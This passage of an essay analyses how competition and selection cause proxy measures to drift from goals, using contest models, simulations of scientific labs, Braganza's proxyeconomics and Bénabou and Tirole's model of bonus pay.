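Each of n actors spends a share x of its effort on what the proxy measures and the rest on what it doesn't. The value of the goal is G = 4x(1 − x). This is highest, at 1, when x is one half, and it is zero when x is 0 or 1. So some work on the measured side is useful, but doing nothing else is worthless. Each actor gives its own G a weight of g, which is its intrinsic motivation. The actors also divide a prize of n × r in proportion to their x. The prize grows with the number of actors, so the average share is always r. An actor's payoff is

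g × 4x(1 − x) + n × r × x / (the total of everyone's x).

An actor that raises its x slightly beyond one half loses goal value at the rate 4g(2x − 1). It gains prize money at the rate n × r × (the others' total) / (everyone's total)². We want a symmetric equilibrium, where all the actors choose the same x and none can do better by changing it alone. The others' total is then (n − 1)x and everyone's total is nx, so the gain comes to r(n − 1)/(nx). Setting the gain equal to the loss and multiplying both sides by x gives

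4g × x(2x − 1) = r(n − 1)/n.

For comparison, a single agent that has no rivals and earns a fixed r for each unit of x chooses x = 1/2 + r/(8g), or 1 if the formula gives more than that. The table shows the results for r = 1.

| | x when g = 1 | G when g = 1 | x when g = 1/4 | G when g = 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One actor in the contest | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Two rivals | 0.604 | 0.957 | 0.809 | 0.618 |
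| Ten rivals | 0.668 | 0.887 | 0.966 | 0.132 |
| Very many rivals | 0.683 | 0.866 | 1 | 0 |
| One agent earning r per unit | 0.625 | 0.938 | 1 | 0 |

In the first four rows, removing an actor's last rival also removes the connection between its score and its reward, because an actor alone in the contest gets the whole prize for any x above zero. Those rows alone therefore can't show that competition itself causes the drift or that removing it would cure the drift. In the bottom row, the lone agent's reward still depends on its score, and it drifts further than two rivals do. With strong motivation, it takes three rivals to drift further than the lone agent. With weak motivation, the lone agent gives up the goal entirely, while two rivals still deliver 62% of the goal's value.

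Adding rivals has a limited effect. Going from two rivals to infinitely many doubles the right-hand side of the equation, from r/2 to r, which has the same effect as doubling the reward for two rivals or halving their intrinsic motivation. Even this effect depends on the prize growing with the number of actors. If the prize stays at 2 and g is 1, increasing the number of rivals from two to ten lowers x from 0.604 to 0.542, because each actor has less to gain from a higher score.

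Total drift is possible in the model but not inevitable. With very many rivals it happens only if r is at least 4g, and with two rivals only if r is at least 8g. It does so much damage because the model assumes that the work is worthless without its unmeasured part, like the bridge with no bolts. The model also keeps every actor in business however badly it does, so it leaves out any gradual replacement of the losers.

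Competition adds drift that the rivals themselves would like to stop, which pay by the unit does not. When r = g = 1 and both rivals choose x = 0.5, each gets 1 from the goal and 1 from the prize, for a total of 2. If one moves to 0.604, its payoff rises to 2.05 and its rival's falls to 1.91. Once both have moved, each gets 1.96, so both would welcome a rule that sent them back. The lone agent would oppose such a rule, because drifting raises its payoff from 1.50 to 1.56 and its employer pays the difference. A contest can therefore involve less drift than a piece rate and still be a trap of the kind Alexander describes.

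### Five ways for agents to spoil each other's plans

The actors in this contest understand the rules perfectly, but real actors often misjudge each other. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2019) sorts the resulting failures into five kinds. Manheim has since said that a key point of the paper is that all five are really single-agent failures caused by misaligned goals or failed coordination. If he is right, rivals make the existing ways a measure can go wrong more likely but add no new ones.

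His claim works well for accidental steering, in which several agents together push a system somewhere that at least one of them didn't expect. Fishing fleets in different regions may each take a catch that would be safe on its own, but together pass the threshold at which the whole fish population collapses. Manheim also cites two simple pricing programs on Amazon that reacted to each other until an ordinary biology book cost tens of millions of dollars. One fleet taking the same total catch would have caused the same collapse, so this is a familiar extremal failure, but one fleet would know its total catch. In one of Manheim's models, even cooperating agents cross the threshold because none of them can see what the others are doing. A single controller would avoid this only if it could see the total.

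Coordination failure, in which agents clash although their goals are compatible, is harder to fit into this account. In Manheim's model, agents bid for a fixed resource and receive it in proportion to their bids, just as the actors in the contest divide their prize. The more they bid, the less they have left for using the resource. His example is scientists who put so much effort into winning grants that the harm from competing sometimes outweighs the benefit of the money.

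Manheim says that all five failures come from models that don't fully account for how other agents behave. This may be true of his bidders, who all want the resource to do the most total good and would have no reason to outbid one another if they understood the situation. But the two rivals in the contest understand everything, including the measures, and still lose because each also wants a bigger share for itself. Their loss has the cause that Manheim names, but it isn't a single-agent failure.

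It does look like an extremal failure to whoever set up the contest. Suppose a ministry has only ever seen schools that spend less than half their effort on tested work. Among those schools, more effort on tested work goes with more learning. If the ministry then rewards test scores strongly enough to push schools past one half, the relationship reverses, which is an extremal failure for the ministry. So Manheim's remark is right about the ministry's position but not the schools'.

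In adversarial misalignment, an opponent exploits gaps in another agent's model of the world. A chess program, for example, may choose the openings that the other player plays worst. Manheim also describes electricity markets that set prices by a known calculation, which allows a power plant's owner to schedule maintenance to move prices in its favour, as Enron did legally. In his simplest model, the victim chooses options using a noisy measure, and the opponent presents it with options that have especially large errors. This is formally the same as the regressional failure, but the reassuring results about that failure do not account for an opponent selecting the errors, because they assume that errors occur by chance.

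Input spoofing and filtering distort the evidence the victim relies on. A seller can post false reviews of its own product or discourage unhappy customers from writing any. Traders can fake demand by placing orders they intend to cancel, or they can hide real trades. The victim ends up with an unrepresentative sample, as it might from a badly placed gauge, but unlike the gauge, a seller or trader can adapt when the victim corrects for the distortion.

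The last failure is goal co-option, in which an opponent controls the system that the victim runs on and can change the victim's reward, data or output. Reducing this to a single-agent failure seems forced to me.

 The victim's original measure may have been flawless, and nothing about its relation to the goal has changed. Someone has replaced it.

The boundaries between the five categories also aren't firm. In an earlier post, *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions*, Manheim wrote that he wanted the list to be complete and free of overlaps but wasn't sure it was either. In that post, he classified an attacker finding exploitable quirks in another agent's goal as goal co-option, but the paper lists the same case under adversarial failures.

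Manheim calls these failures unavoidable in some senses, because every agent has to simplify the world and other agents are among the hardest things to simplify. This is a good reason to expect errors, but we can't infer their size from it. He wrote in 2019 that the failures seen so far had done little damage, and that people could reduce or avoid many such failures by anticipating them.

Which remedies work also depends on whether there are other agents. A lone optimiser can protect itself by optimising less hard, for instance by picking at random among its better options instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. Manheim thinks this can prevent accidental over-optimisation, but does not protect against agents who set out to exploit others or against failures that arise from the interaction between agents.

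## Whether selection removes the actors who hold to the goal

In the contest between rivals, everyone stays in business and adjusts to the rewards. Proxy drift can also happen when nobody adjusts, if the actors who score badly go out of business.

Suppose one school in ten drills its pupils on old exam papers, the rest have their pupils read novels, and no head teacher ever changes their mind. Each year poor results close 5% of the drilling schools and 15% of the novel-reading schools. Each new school copies a surviving one at random. The ratio of drilling schools to novel-reading schools then grows by a factor of 0.95/0.85, or about 12%, every year. After 20 years half of the schools drill their pupils, and after 40 years nine in ten do. Asking the heads to resist the pressure of the test would be useless, since none of them is giving in to it.

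### How poor methods spread among honest scientists

*The natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) models this process with 100 simulated laboratories, none of which cheats. Each lab has three traits. Its power is the chance that it detects a real effect. Its effort, from 1 to 100, is how much care it takes to avoid false positives, which are reports of effects that don't exist. Its replication rate is the share of its studies that repeat published work. One in ten new hypotheses is true. For new hypotheses, labs can publish every positive result and no negative ones.

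Careful work is slow, so a lab with effort e starts a study in any given time step with probability 1 − 0.2 × log₁₀ e. If its power is W, its false-positive rate is W / (1 + (1 − W)e). The labs start with a power of 0.8 and an effort of 75, which makes the false-positive rate 5%. The table, calculated from these formulas, shows what happens when a lab that does only new research takes less care.

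| Effort | False-positive rate | Papers per 100 steps | True findings among them | Share of papers that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 5% | 7.8 | 5.0 | 36% |
| 15 | 20% | 19.9 | 6.1 | 69% |
| 1 | 67% | 68.0 | 8.0 | 88% |

The least careful lab publishes almost nine times as many papers as the most careful one. It starts 1.6 times as many studies, and each is over five times as likely to produce a publishable result, mostly because so many false hypotheses pass its tests. It also publishes more true findings than the careful lab, but a reader cannot tell them from the false ones, which outnumber them by more than seven to one.

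At the end of each step, the oldest of ten randomly chosen labs closes. Then, from another random ten, the lab with the highest accumulated payoff founds a new lab. The founder is usually a lab that has published a lot. The new lab inherits its parent's traits, occasionally with a small random change. Without replication, nothing in this process depends on whether the parent's findings were true.

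Smaldino and McElreath held statistical power at 0.8 and let effort evolve, and effort fell while the share of false findings rose. When they held effort constant and let power evolve, the labs came to declare every hypothesis true.

In the model, effort still fell to its minimum when half of all studies were replications, even under conditions very favourable to replication. A lab could always publish a replication, which was worth half as much as a new finding, and a lab whose own finding failed to replicate lost 100 times what the finding had earned. A simpler version without evolution, which compared careful and careless labs, shows why. With enough replication, the careful labs could do better on average, but the highest payoffs still went to careless labs that had been lucky enough not to get caught. Since the lab with the highest payoff out of ten founds the next lab, a few lucky careless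 labs matter more than the average.

In *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023) had a programmer rebuild the model from its published description without first looking at the original code. All the main results held except one, which came from a programming error. A lab's replication rate could evolve, but the lab kept using its original rate. In the corrected version, labs first turn to careless replications, which are easy to publish, until nearly every study is a replication. By then effort has fallen so far that careless new research is more rewarding, and replication declines again. The original model didn't show this rise and fall, but effort ends up just as low in both versions.

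The evidence from real science is less clear than the simulation's results. Smaldino and McElreath gathered 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences, covering papers from 1960 to 2011. On average, the studies had only a 24% chance of detecting a small effect, and this didn't improve over the decades despite repeated complaints from statisticians. We'd expect no improvement if selection favours small, quick studies, but the model predicts a decline, and power didn't fall. Methods may already have been as poor as they could get before 1960, or something may have kept them from getting worse. Smaldino and McElreath say that publication counts are rarely all that matters in a scientist's career, and that in some fields attention to quality may be enough to cancel the effect.

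Later work with the model gives a reason not to judge scientists' methods by the published literature alone. *Open science and modified funding lotteries* (Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens, 2019) found many conditions in which reforms such as better peer review cut the share of false findings in print much more than they cut labs' own false-positive rates. Journals caught more of the errors, but universities still hired and promoted whoever published the most.

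### An angle between proxy and goal

Nobody in these laboratories can act on a wish to find the truth. Braganza's simulation also includes selection, but adds agents who care about the goal.

It represents the proxy and the goal as two arrows drawn from the same point. The angle between them, γ, measures how good the proxy is. At 0° the two are identical. At 90° work aimed purely at the proxy does nothing for the goal, and beyond 90° it does harm. Each agent's way of working, which Braganza calls its practice, is a third arrow. The length of this arrow is the agent's effort e, and θ is its angle from the proxy arrow. The agent then produces

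- a proxy score of e × cos θ
- a goal value of e × cos(γ − θ)

When γ = 45°, a pure proxy practice (θ = 0°) yields 1 unit of proxy score and 0.71 units of goal value per unit of effort. A halfway practice (θ = 22.5°) yields 0.92 of each, and a pure goal practice (θ = 45°) yields 0.71 of the proxy and 1 of the goal. Even total drift would therefore leave 71% of the goal value the same effort could have produced. In this model, proxy fidelity is the cosine of γ.

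The cost of effort is e² divided by the agent's talent, which averages 10. For an agent of average talent, a proxy score of 10 costs 10 with the pure proxy practice, 11.7 with the halfway practice and 20 with the pure goal practice, so the pure goal agent has a much larger competitive disadvantage than the halfway agent. At the same score, the halfway agent produces 41% more goal value than the pure proxy agent for only 17% more cost.

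A typical run has 100 agents and repeats the following steps.

1. The agents take turns to look at everyone's proxy scores and adjust their effort. Each weighs the goal value it produces, multiplied by its intrinsic motivation g, against the cost of effort and its standing in the competition.
2. That standing depends on a survival threshold. The intensity of competition, c, is the share of agents below it, so at c = 0.9 only the top 10% are safe. Agents care about how far they are from the threshold, and they feel a shortfall 2.25 times as strongly as an equal surplus. (This comes from prospect theory, a psychological account of how people weigh gains and losses.)
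3. Some of the losers leave for good, and the offspring of randomly chosen winners replace them. A newcomer inherits its parent's θ, with a random change of about 2°, but its talent is drawn afresh.

Braganza started the agents with practices spread evenly between the proxy and the goal. When g was zero, the average practice moved towards the proxy, and faster when competition was more intense, much as in the model of the laboratories. Some very talented agents ended up below the threshold although they contributed more to the goal than many of the winners.

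Competition also helped, because it made agents work harder and kept the talented ones in. After 100 steps, with γ at 45° and no intrinsic motivation, goal achievement peaked when competition (c) was about 0.6. Above that level, many agents gave up because the threshold was out of reach, starting with those whose practices were goal-oriented. This discouragement explains most of the result, since the best level was still about 0.7 when Braganza switched selection off. With γ at 90°, goal achievement peaked at a much lower level of competition, but proxy scores still peaked at about 0.6, so anyone relying on them would have chosen far too much competition.

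In runs of 10,000 steps with g set to 1, the drift stopped before practices became purely proxy-oriented. The stopping point depended on γ and g and was similar at every intensity of competition, which mainly determined how quickly the agents reached it. The best intensity was about 0.2, compared with 0.6 in the short runs. This difference cannot be attributed to time alone, because only the long runs included intrinsic motivation.

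This result undermines the claim that selection must remove everything that serves the goal at the proxy's expense. The title of an earlier version of the paper, *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition* (Braganza, 2019), seems to make that claim, but its abstract describes an "equilibrium level of corruption" that depends on the quality of the proxy and the strength of intrinsic motivation. Both versions support the view that some drift will happen and that it will stop somewhere.

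### Why the drift stops where it does

An agent whose practice moves closer to the proxy needs less effort to reach a given score, but it also gets less satisfaction from the work, so it makes less effort. According to Braganza, drift stops when agents that move any closer to the proxy are no longer motivated enough to survive.

A simpler version of the model, which is not Braganza's own, shows exactly where that happens. Instead of comparing itself with a threshold, each agent gets a fixed reward k for every point of proxy score. If its talent is t, its payoff is

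g × e × cos(γ − θ) + k × e × cos θ − e²/t.

The best level of effort is then

e = (t/2) × [g × cos(γ − θ) + k × cos θ].

The table uses γ = 45°, t = 10 and k = 1. In the first three columns of results g is also 1.

| Practice angle θ | Effort | Proxy score | Goal value | Proxy score if g = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 8.54 | 8.54 | 6.04 | 5.00 |
| 11.25° | 9.06 | 8.89 | 7.53 | 4.81 |
| 22.5° | 9.24 | 8.54 | 8.54 | 4.27 |
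| 45° | 8.54 | 6.04 | 8.54 | 2.50 |

Without intrinsic motivation, the pure proxy practice scores highest, so selection leads to 0°. When agents have intrinsic motivation, those at 11.25° score highest. They work harder than the pure proxy agents because they find the work more worthwhile, and at such a small angle nearly all of the extra effort still raises their proxy score. Selection by proxy score therefore preserves some attention to the goal, although the goal is not a criterion for selection.

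If the agents could choose their own practices, they would pick 22.5°, where their payoff is highest. In general, the angle φ that they would choose satisfies

tan φ = g × sin γ / (k + g × cos γ).

Selection leads to a θ of exactly half of φ, because the proxy score is proportional to cos θ × cos(θ − φ), which is largest when θ is halfway between 0 and φ. Braganza found something very close to this in the full simulation, where the equilibrium angle roughly doubled when he let agents adjust their practices as well as their effort. So people who care about the goal and can decide how to work drift less than people who copy whoever survived.

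If g is only 0.1, the formula implies that selection stops at about 2°, which is almost total drift. We can therefore conclude very little from the existence of an equilibrium until we know how much people care about the goal compared with the reward. A larger k also moves the equilibrium towards the proxy. This doesn't conflict with Braganza's finding that the intensity of competition mainly affects speed, because his c determines how many agents are below the threshold, not how much each further point is worth to them.

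### If people also inherit their motivation

Everyone in Braganza's simulation has the same fixed motivation, g, and newcomers inherit only their parent's practice angle. Yet he defines practices broadly enough to include norms and moral valuations, which people pick up from their supervisors and colleagues. On that definition, newcomers should inherit motivation too, and selection could then strengthen or weaken motivation, which is the only thing that stops the drift.

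The simpler model gives a clear answer if agents choose their own practices. Their proxy score is then

(t/2) × (k + g × cos γ).

When γ is 45°, raising g from 0 to 1 increases the score from 5 to 8.54, so selection would favour agents who care more about the goal. When γ is 90°, g doesn't affect the score. When γ is 120°, the same increase in g cuts the score from 5 to 2.5, so selection would favour agents who care less. Braganza reports the same pattern for a fixed g, which raises proxy performance when γ is below 90° and can lower it when γ is above 90°.

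If this is right, selection preserves intrinsic motivation where the proxy is fairly good and removes it where the proxy is harmful. Drift would then be greatest where it does the most damage. Braganza argues that γ "may often be closer to 90° than 0°" because social systems are so complex, but nobody has measured it.

When agents inherit both their practice and their motivation, the result can depend on where they start. At γ = 120° with k = 1, once practices have settled, selection lowers motivation, g, if it is below 1 and raises it if it is above 1. Very motivated agents work hard enough to score well despite the bad proxy.

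This assumes that people who care more do more work in total. If everyone has the same fixed number of hours, as in the earlier two-task model, a teacher who cares more about reading will get lower test scores whenever drilling is the quickest way to raise them. So even with a fairly good proxy, selection could favor or remove people who care more, depending on whether caring makes them work more or only spend their time differently.

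Selection might also change what people care about. Braganza points out that a scientist may use a questionable method to win funding for her staff, and that many people would find this more ethical than letting them lose their jobs to avoid a distant and uncertain harm to science. He suggests that competition on a proxy may favour people who put loyalty first. Such people could be highly principled and still contribute to the drift.

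### When whole groups compete

Schools belong to districts, scientists work for universities and employees work for firms. If these larger groups also survive or fail, selection among them can oppose the selection within them.

Suppose two universities have 100 labs each, and 80 labs are careful at the first but only 20 at the second. Each decade, the ratio of careless to careful labs grows by a factor of 1.2 at both universities. But a funder can tell whose findings hold up, so it doubles the size of the first university every decade and halves the second. After ten years, the share of careful labs has fallen from 80% to 77% at the first university and from 20% to 17% at the second. Across both universities, it has risen from 50% to 65%, because most labs now belong to the first.

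It reaches 70% after two decades, then falls to 69% and 66%. By then nearly every lab belongs to the first university, so the funder has little left to choose from, while careless labs keep spreading inside it. Selection among groups can hold back drift permanently only if new differences between groups keep appearing and bad groups disappear quickly enough. It also requires a funder who sees something closer to the goal than a count of papers.

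John and colleagues claim more generally that drift is limited when the regulator is itself under selection. They use "regulator" for whoever or whatever rewards or selects agents by a proxy, such as a government, a firm or a population of peahens choosing mates. The University of Bonn's *What do peacock’s feathers have to do with test scores in education?* (2023), an interview with Braganza about the article, gives the example of a firm whose performance indicators have gone so wrong that its products are unusable. Such a firm would soon go bankrupt, so its managers have a strong reason to keep the indicators under control.

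But bankruptcy selects for profit, which is itself a proxy. A firm that pays its salespeople by the number of calls they make will lose to one that pays them for finding loyal customers, but a firm that pays them for selling bad loans may survive if the loans make money before anyone notices the problem. Braganza notes that a badly corrupted economy could consist entirely of efficient firms. Competition between firms therefore limits each firm's drift away from profit, but it may increase the whole economy's drift away from what people want.

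Even where higher-level selection works, it can allow a great deal of waste first. In the University of Bonn interview's account of peacocks, a large tail may have started as a useful sign of a healthy male. Because peahens preferred larger tails, tails grew very large before natural selection stopped them, at the point where the harm to the males' survival outweighed the advantage in mating.

Selection among regulators also gives little protection against anything new. John and colleagues describe dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, as a proxy for how valuable an action is. Natural selection shaped this system over a long time, and it usually serves the animal well. Addictive drugs trigger the signal directly, so the brain learns to overvalue taking them, and the person may neglect food, friends and health. Natural selection could not have adapted the brain to every chemical people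 would later discover. A school system that has survived for a century could be just as unprepared for a new way of raising test scores.

Whole societies mostly lack a higher level of selection like this. A market can eliminate a badly run firm, but Braganza argues that nothing similar eliminates a badly designed market or system of academic careers. Economists often assume that firms' proxies carry at least some information about the goal, because useless measures would not have survived. Braganza concludes that we can't assume this about the proxies used by whole markets or academic systems. He may overstate the contrast, since countries copy each other's institutions and sometimes abandon their own. But this is slow, and it does nothing about a practice that every country has adopted. A single controlling agent with authority over everyone would also have no competitor at its own level,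 so it would have to find and correct its mistakes without this kind of selection.

A more basic objection is that there may be no single goal for behaviour to drift away from. The psychologist José-Miguel Fernández-Dols (2024) raised this objection in a commentary published alongside the article by John and colleagues. He argues that abstract goals have several meanings, and that a concrete measure is usually an impossible translation of them. In his view, whether people call the measure a success depends on how willing they are to keep up the illusion that it works. In their reply, *Teleonomy, legibility, and diversity*, Braganza, John and colleagues (2024) say that the commentaries as a whole confirmed their main proposition, but Fernández-Dols rejects the idea that proxies succeed or fail at all.

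Fernández-Dols's objection is a good reason not to read too much precision into γ. If parents disagree about what education is for, there are several goal arrows, and the same test may be 30° from one and 100° from another. A school that drifts towards the test might serve some parents better and others worse. The objection has less force where people agree on at least part of the goal. Scientists, for example, disagree about which research matters most, but hardly any of them want 88% of the positive findings in the literature to be false.

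## One employer compared with several that compete for the same workers

Employers compete with one another for staff, and this can change how they pay. In *Bonus Culture*, Bénabou and Tirole (2016) keep the workers and the job the same and vary only the competition between employers, so their model is close to a direct comparison of one employer with several.

Sandy Weill, a former head of Citigroup, told the American inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis why banks had kept their dangerous pay schemes: "this one's doing it, so how can I not do it". He said a bank that held back would lose its people.

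### The job and the pay

Take a bank's loan officers. The bank can count the loans each officer sells, but it can't tell how carefully she checked that the borrowers could repay. This is the basic multitask problem again, with two additions: officers differ in ability, and only the officer knows how able she is. In the model,

- a is her effort on checking and b is her effort on selling
- θ is her talent, so that she sells θ + b loans
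- v is her work ethic, meaning the satisfaction she gets from each unit of checking (her intrinsic motivation)
- y is her bonus per loan and z is her fixed pay
- A is what a unit of checking is worth to the bank, and B is what a loan is worth.

Her payoff is

va + y(θ + b) + z − (a²/2 + b²/2 + γab),

where the bracket is the cost of her effort. The number γ, between 0 and 1, measures how much more tiring one task becomes when she is busy with the other. The bank's profit from her is

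Aa + (B − y)(θ + b) − z.

The bank in this model isn't fooled by its own measure. It knows what checking is worth and loses money when officers neglect it.

The example below uses the paper's formulas with made-up numbers. A and B are both 12, v is 6 and γ is one half, with all amounts in thousands of pounds. A quarter of the officers are able (θ = 2) and sell two more loans than the ordinary ones (θ = 0) for the same effort. Any officer could get a payoff of 60 by working elsewhere.

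An officer sells until the effort of one more loan costs her as much as the bonus, and checks until one more unit costs her v. Her efforts are therefore

a = (v − γy)/(1 − γ²) and b = (y − γv)/(1 − γ²).

A higher bonus moves effort from checking to selling. Bénabou and Tirole call a bonus socially best if it maximises the officer's payoff and the bank's profit added together. One more loan adds B − y to that sum, since the bank gains B and the officer spends effort worth y. One unit less of checking costs the bank A, while the satisfaction the officer loses just equals the effort she saves. For each extra loan that a higher bonus brings in, γ units of checking disappear, so the best bonus satisfies B − y = γA, or

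y* = B − γA.

In the example, y* is 6. At that bonus, every officer puts 4 units of effort into each task, and the sum is 96 for an ordinary officer and 120 for an able one. At any other bonus y, the loss per officer is (y − y*)²/(2(1 − γ²)), which here is (y − 6)²/1.5.

### If employers can see who is able

When employers can see each officer's ability, competition raises fixed pay but doesn't change the bonus or how officers work. A sole employer would pay everyone 6 per loan, because that makes the total as large as possible, and then set fixed pay so low that each officer gets only 60. Competing employers would also pay 6 per loan, but they would bid up fixed pay until they made no profit, from 36 to 72 for an ordinary officer and from 24 to 84 for an able one.

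So within this model, rivalry between employers causes no proxy drift by itself. It does so only when employers can't see ability.

### A sole employer sets bonuses too low

Suppose the sole employer can't tell which officers are able and offers everyone the contract it designed for ordinary officers, with fixed pay of 36 and a bonus of 6 per loan. An able officer earns bonuses on two more loans than an ordinary officer does, so she ends up with 72, although she would have stayed for 60. Economists call the extra 12 her rent.

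The employer can reduce this rent by making the ordinary contract less attractive to able officers. It cuts the ordinary bonus to 5.5 and raises fixed pay just enough to keep ordinary officers at 60. An able officer who took this contract would now be only 11 above her alternative, so the employer can offer her a separate contract, still with a bonus of 6, that leaves her equally well off. This saves 1 on each able officer but costs 0.17 on each ordinary officer, whose bonus is no longer the best one. With three ordinary officers to every able one, the employer loses 0.51 for every 1 it saves.

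In general the sole employer sets the ordinary bonus at

y* − (1 − γ²) × (q_H/q_L) × Δθ,

where q_H and q_L are the shares of able and ordinary officers and Δθ is the difference in talent. Able officers get y*. In the example the average loss is 0.125 per officer. The ordinary officers sell a little less than they should and check a little more, so behaviour moves slightly away from the proxy.

### Competing employers set them too high

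Competing employers want to attract able officers, who each bring in 24 more than ordinary ones. If employers could see ability, they would pass on part of this as higher fixed pay. But they can't see it, so if they offered that pay, an ordinary officer could claim to be able and collect it too. She would then get 108 when she is worth only 96 to her employer.

A high bonus discourages this because it is worth more to somebody who sells more. It serves the same purpose as the useless difficult task in van Boxtel's rat race, but here the waste is neglected checking.

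Employers raise the able officers' bonus until an ordinary officer no longer gains by pretending, which happens at the y that satisfies

(y − y*)²/(2(1 − γ²)) = (B − y) × Δθ.

The left side is the value lost because the high bonus distorts effort. Employers make no profit, so whoever holds the contract bears that loss. The right side is the part of the able officers' extra value that employers pay as fixed salary, which an ordinary officer posing as able would collect. In the example, both sides equal 6 when the bonus is 9. Ordinary officers still get a bonus of 6, but able officers now put 8 units of effort into selling and 2 into checking, instead of 4 into each. The average loss is 1.5 per officer, twelve times the loss under the sole employer.

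An employer that wants more checking can't easily go back alone. Suppose it offers a bonus of 6 with enough fixed pay to match the 114 that able officers get elsewhere. It makes 6 on each able officer it hires, but ordinary officers will want this contract too, and it loses 6 on each of those. With three of them to every able officer, it loses money. (If more than a third of officers were able, an employer could profit by offering a suitable pair of contracts, with the able subsidising the ordinary. Competition would then have no stable outcome in the model, apart from one in which employers choose their offers at random.)

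This supports Alexander's claim that no actor can stop the drift alone, even though the employers here understand the measure's faults and pay for them. But it doesn't show that the drift is total. The bonus always stays below B, the full value of a loan, and half of the checking remains in the example.

Bénabou and Tirole also consider a version in which employers can measure both tasks, but measure long-term work less precisely, and workers dislike risk. Competition raises the bonuses on both tasks. But if the measure of long-term work is noisy enough, the bonus on short-term work rises so much more that workers still do less long-term work. This may explain why firms use so little deferred pay. Each would like to use more, but none can do so profitably while its rivals don't.

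### When competition does more harm

With these effort costs, and provided able workers are scarce enough for competition to settle down, competition loses more than the sole employer when

q_H/(2q_L) + √(q_H/q_L) < (γ/(1 − γ²)) × (A/Δθ).

In the example the left side is 0.74 and the right side is 4, so the condition holds easily. It is more likely to hold when

- the unmeasured work is valuable (A is large)
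- the two tasks compete strongly for effort (γ is close to 1)
- able workers are rare
- the difference in talent is small.

If checking were worth 2 a unit instead of 12, the loss under competition would be 0.10, while the loss under a sole employer would still be 0.125. If no unmeasured work were valuable, competition would always be better, because employers would then pay workers the full value of what they sell, which is the right bonus.

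When workers differ only slightly in talent, a sole employer causes a smaller loss than competing employers do. Both losses shrink as the difference in talent shrinks, but the sole employer's shrinks faster. Any distortion reduces the sole employer's own profit, so it distorts pay only slightly when there is little rent to recover. A competing employer that raises its bonus ignores the harm to its rivals, who must either distort their own pay or lose their best staff.

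### Why welfare rises and then falls

Most labour markets lie somewhere between these extremes. Bénabou and Tirole represent them with two employers at opposite ends of a line and workers spread evenly between. Travelling the whole line costs a worker t, so a lower t strengthens competition by making it easier for each employer to attract workers who live near the other. Workers must make the same journey to reach their outside alternative, so changing t affects competition between the employers without making other work more or less attractive relative to working for either employer.

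The table applies this to the loan officers, from the weakest competition to the strongest.

| Travel cost t | Bonus, ordinary | Bonus, able | Able officer's advantage | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sole employer | 5.5 | 6 | 11 | 0.125 |
| 97 | 5.75 | 6 | 11.5 | 0.03 |
| 48 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| 12 | 6 | 6.9 | 13.8 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 6 | 8 | 16 | 0.67 |
| 0 | 6 | 9 | 18 | 1.5 |

The fourth column shows how much better off an able officer is than an ordinary one. This advantage grows with every step towards stronger competition, and at first that improves efficiency. The sole employer cut ordinary officers' bonuses only to limit the able officers' advantage. Once a rival forces it to give able officers more, it has less reason to make that cut, and the ordinary bonus rises towards 6.

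When t is 48, able officers can demand an advantage of 12, which is exactly what they get when everyone has a bonus of 6. Nobody's effort is distorted. As competition increases further, they can demand more than 12, and employers can't provide it through fixed pay without attracting ordinary officers as well. They provide it through bonuses above 6, and the loss begins to grow. Welfare therefore has the shape of a hill when plotted against competition. (This excludes the cost of travel.)

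In the model, the best level of competition is higher if workers can choose whether to acquire skills, though it is still short of perfect competition. Workers are more willing to train when a rival employer will pay for what they have learned.

It is much less certain where actual markets stand on the hill. Bénabou and Tirole suggest that finance in the United States and Britain is past the top and that many sectors in continental Europe haven't reached it. As a test, they propose that competition has gone too far if strengthening it makes performance pay account for more of the inequality in earnings. They also cite Cuñat and Guadalupe, who found that when deregulation increased competition among American banks, executives' variable pay rose and their fixed pay fell.

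This fits the model, but the evidence is about pay and doesn't directly measure neglected work. The proposed test has the same weakness, since it infers a loss of value from earnings data and is only as reliable as the model behind it. In a 2013 survey by the law firm Labaton Sucharow, which Bénabou and Tirole also cite, 26% of finance professionals said their company's pay plans encouraged staff to compromise ethical standards or break the law. That result is more relevant to neglected work, but the survey didn't compare firms facing strong and weak competition.

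### Capping the bonus

Under perfect competition, a regulator who knew the best bonus could ban any higher one. Employers could no longer use the bonus to sort officers, so they would all offer the same contract, with a bonus of 6 and fixed pay of 75. Effort would return to 4 and 4, and the loss would disappear.

In the example, ordinary officers go from 96 to 99 under the cap, but able officers fall from 114 to 111. This contradicts Bénabou and Tirole's claim that a cap of this kind benefits both types of worker. The paper's conditions also rule out a gain for both, because its competitive equilibrium exists only if no set of contracts that breaks even could make both types better off. The total does rise, as they claim, but able workers would have good reason to oppose the cap.

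A cap can also fail if employers find another way to sort workers. They might let able staff sit on other companies' boards, allow doctors to run private practices, or make it easier to leave. Suppose a perk that costs the employer 1 is worth λ_H to an able worker and less, λ_L, to an ordinary one. Employers will turn to perks under a cap if

(1 − λ_H)/(λ_H − λ_L) < q_L/q_H.

If able officers value the perk at 0.5 and ordinary ones at 0.3, the left side is 2.5 and the right side is 3. With the bonus capped at 6, employers give each able officer perks that cost 17.1 and are worth half that to her. The average loss is 2.1, compared with 1.5 without a cap. If ordinary officers valued the perk at 0.4, the perk would separate the two groups too poorly to be worth using, and the cap would work.

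The regulator therefore has to know both the right bonus and what employers will do instead. A small tax on all earnings requires less knowledge. In the model, if employers aren't already using perks, the tax always helps because it narrows the gap between what able and ordinary workers get from the same contract, so employers can use smaller bonuses to separate the two groups.

### If workers differ in ethics

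When everyone has the same ability but some care more about the unmeasured work, a sole employer, rather than competing employers, pushes behaviour towards the proxy. It sets bonuses too high for the less motivated workers, again to reduce rent. More motivated workers spend less of their effort on selling, so they would rather not take a contract with a high bonus and low fixed pay.

Bénabou and Tirole conclude that competition removes this distortion and gives every worker the best bonus. In another version of their model, some workers do more good for their colleagues or the firm, but all workers enjoy the same things. No contract can then separate these workers from the others, so employers choose the same bonus with or without competition.

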